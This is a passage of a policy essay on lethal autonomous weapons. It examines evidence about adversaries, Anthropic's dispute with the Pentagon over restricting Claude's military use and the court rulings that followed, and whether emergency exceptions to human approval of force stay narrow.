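Carns's argument depends on what adversaries do, and there is little public evidence about that. Western officials have been predicting since at least 2016 that an enemy would hand decisions to machines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records the view that America may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Officials often repeat this view as though competitors had already developed them.

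The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the argument about speed better than most. Computers can help people observe and understand a situation faster, but as long as a person makes the decision, the whole process can't go faster than that person. If adversaries let the machine decide, they will be faster by orders of magnitude. The article claims that adversaries are already moving toward machine speed faster than America is, but on whether they will let machines decide, it says only that they "may not accept the same ceiling".

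The article's figures come from cyberattacks. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack on it fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. This is good evidence that network defenders have less time to respond, but it doesn't show that an army has removed people from decisions to kill, and the article calls lethal decisions the harder case.

For Russia, the best-known physical evidence is the Zaporizhzhia drone. It apparently had no antenna, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that it carried cameras and an Nvidia chip. Such a chip could help a drone recognise targets, but it could also compare the ground with stored pictures to help the drone navigate when satellite signals fail. Even if this drone chose its victims, one case wouldn't be enough to establish whether Russian commanders had made this a general practice.

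Secrecy explains some of the gap, since armies don't publicize such things and a software setting leaves few traces. Intelligence agencies may know much more than they publish. But a minister who wants public support for a weaker safeguard could at least say whether the claim rests on captured weapons, intercepted orders or a guess about the enemy's character. Finding software that selects targets in many captured drones from different units would be far stronger evidence than anything now public.

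Adversaries can find support for the same fear about the West in official sources, which now include the American doctrine's sentence about completely autonomous systems.

Weak evidence can still justify preparation. Even a one in five chance that an enemy will field much faster weapons within a few years is a good reason to develop and test an automatic mode, but not to turn it on.

### A limit set by the supplier

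A private company may also refuse to let a government remove the human. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, supplied them to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

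In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which let the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in department work. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented and coercive.

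The Pentagon's best argument for keeping control during a war is that voters can remove a government that uses force badly, but not a company's executives. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when a raid begins, and Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude. NSPM-11 applies this reasoning to other suppliers. According to a Small Wars Journal summary (2026), contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

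Anthropic can answer that it stated its limits openly and that the Pentagon was free to buy another model. A manufacturer that thinks its product will misidentify targets has good reason to say so, much as an engineer would refuse to certify a bridge for heavier lorries. Refusing a use in advance also gives a commander time to find something else, whereas shutting a system down in the middle of a mission could get people killed.

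American courts have so far split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in a related case, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a different legal provision. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended on its actions and not its motives.

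Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. As of late September, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude, but the appeals ruling didn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Lin's ruling was still in effect, and Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

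A supplier's refusal is a crude safeguard. The company can't see the battlefield, so it can't distinguish a ship under missile attack from a drone over a village, and the military can escape the limit by changing suppliers. But allowing "any lawful use" permits more than it seems to, because international humanitarian law doesn't clearly require human approval and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. If suppliers can't set limits, protection depends almost entirely on rules that the weapon's user can change.

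### Does an emergency exception stay an exception?

The Phalanx naval gun is the best evidence that automatic fire can be confined to a narrow use. Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, many of them in defences of this kind. Navies have had automatic guns for over four decades without coming to accept automatic fire at people on land as normal. The guns have a short range and a narrow class of targets, and sailors have their own reasons to fear them when friendly aircraft are near.

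A narrow exception for attacks a crew couldn't otherwise survive may also make officers more likely to respect the general rule of human approval. If the rule forced a crew to let a missile hit its ship, officers would break it in the first serious raid, as navies broke the submarine rules of 1936, and might then take the rest of the rules less seriously.

The best evidence on the other side is the Patriot air-defense system, where the exception became the rule without anyone having to announce it. The guidance in 1984 was not to use Patriot's automatic mode, but by 2003 the Army normally operated it in a largely automatic way.

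The wording of an exception can make it easier to take the human out. "Urgent military need" could describe every month of a long war, and Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine is now in its fifth year. The people who decide whether the need exists also tend to be the ones who will be blamed if a weapon arrives late. An exception worded "because our adversaries won't care" is worse still, since an adversary's character may stay the same for decades, long after any raid has ended.

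A Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026, requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one, so the memo probably pushes officials toward approval. It doesn't change the rules for using the weapons, and many of the delays it is meant to reduce may be pointless, such as repeated safety reviews of the same equipment. It also encourages time limits on approvals, which Directive 3000.09's waiver lacks.

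The US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 limits waivers connected with its contract rules to one year and requires officials to report them, according to the Small Wars Journal summary. The Pentagon could add the same terms to the waiver in Directive 3000.09. This would not slow down a crew under attack, because that waiver concerns how weapons enter service.

An exception is likely to stay narrow if its trigger is something crews can see begin and end, such as a group of missiles approaching a ship. It will probably spread if it depends on an official's opinion of the need or of the enemy. Even a good trigger isn't enough if the automatic mode stays on by default afterwards, so the system should record each period in automatic mode for someone outside the unit to check. A battery that spends two minutes a month in automatic mode is using it as an exception, but if it spends three weeks a month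 there, automatic mode has become its normal setting and the government should have to justify it as such.
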